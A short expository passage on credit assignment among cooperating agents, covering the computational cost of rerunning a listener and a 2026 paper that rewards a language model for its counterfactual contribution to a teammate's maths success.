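This should give a speaker a much clearer signal when its messages matter, though it wouldn't help the two-state pair with 70% odds. It requires a central program that can rerun the listener, which separate learners don't have. It could also take a lot of computation in large teams, since testing 100 messages with four continuations each would mean 400 partial reruns for a single task.

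*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a team's result with the result without one of its agents. One language model thinks about a mathematics problem and another solves it. If the solver would succeed 60% of the time alone and 70% with the first model's help, the first model's contribution is 0.10, whereas a shared reward would give it 0.70 on average. Rewarding the first model for its own contribution reduces its incentive to do nothing and share in the solver's success. The method often improved results, especially on the MATH500 benchmark, but the gains varied between models and datasets.
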